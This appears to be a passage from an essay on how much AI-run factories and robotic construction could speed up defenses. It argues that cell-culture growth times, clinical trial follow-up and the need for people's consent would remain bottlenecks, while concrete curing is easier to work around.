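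Planners could overestimate or underestimate how much AI-run factories and construction will shorten lead times. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and finds "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". But robot shipments are growing fast enough that a plan for 2035 that ignored them would probably be wrong. Contracts for the later stages of a long program could allow cheaper methods.

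### Waits that would remain

Chemistry and biology would limit even very fast factories. Antibody makers usually start with a small frozen vial of cells. Suppose the vial holds ten million cells, they double once a day, and a 15,000-liter tank needs 7.5 trillion to start production. Growing that many would take about 20 days, and making the drug would take about two more weeks. More tanks would increase output but wouldn't deliver the first batch sooner. Freezing 100 times as many cells in advance would save less than a week. Switching to mRNA, which can be made without living cells, would avoid most of the wait.

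The curing time of concrete is easier to work around. Ordinary concrete reaches about two-thirds of its 28-day strength in a week, and factories that warm their panels can often lift them out of the molds the next day. Robots could therefore assemble a building from ready-made panels without waiting a month for each floor.

Trials are harder to shorten. Enrolling more volunteers can't replace a two-month safety follow-up, because observing 100,000 people for a week won't reveal a side effect that appears in the sixth week. Computer simulations might eventually replace some of this testing, but regulators would first have to check them against real trials.

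Some defenses also need people's agreement. Trial volunteers need time to decide, and a town has to accept sewage monitoring. In *Rapid Construction Techniques*, Vernon imagines robots building houses so quickly that a city would have about 1/200 as many active sites at any moment. A few inspectors could then watch all of them by video, but the inspectors and customers would still be among the remaining bottlenecks. If a nursing home needs three months to get permission from its owner and its residents' families, and then a month to install ultraviolet lamps, robots that did the installation in a day would only shorten the project from four months to about three. Asking for permission costs almost nothing and needs no factory, so the home could do it now, before ordering any lamps.
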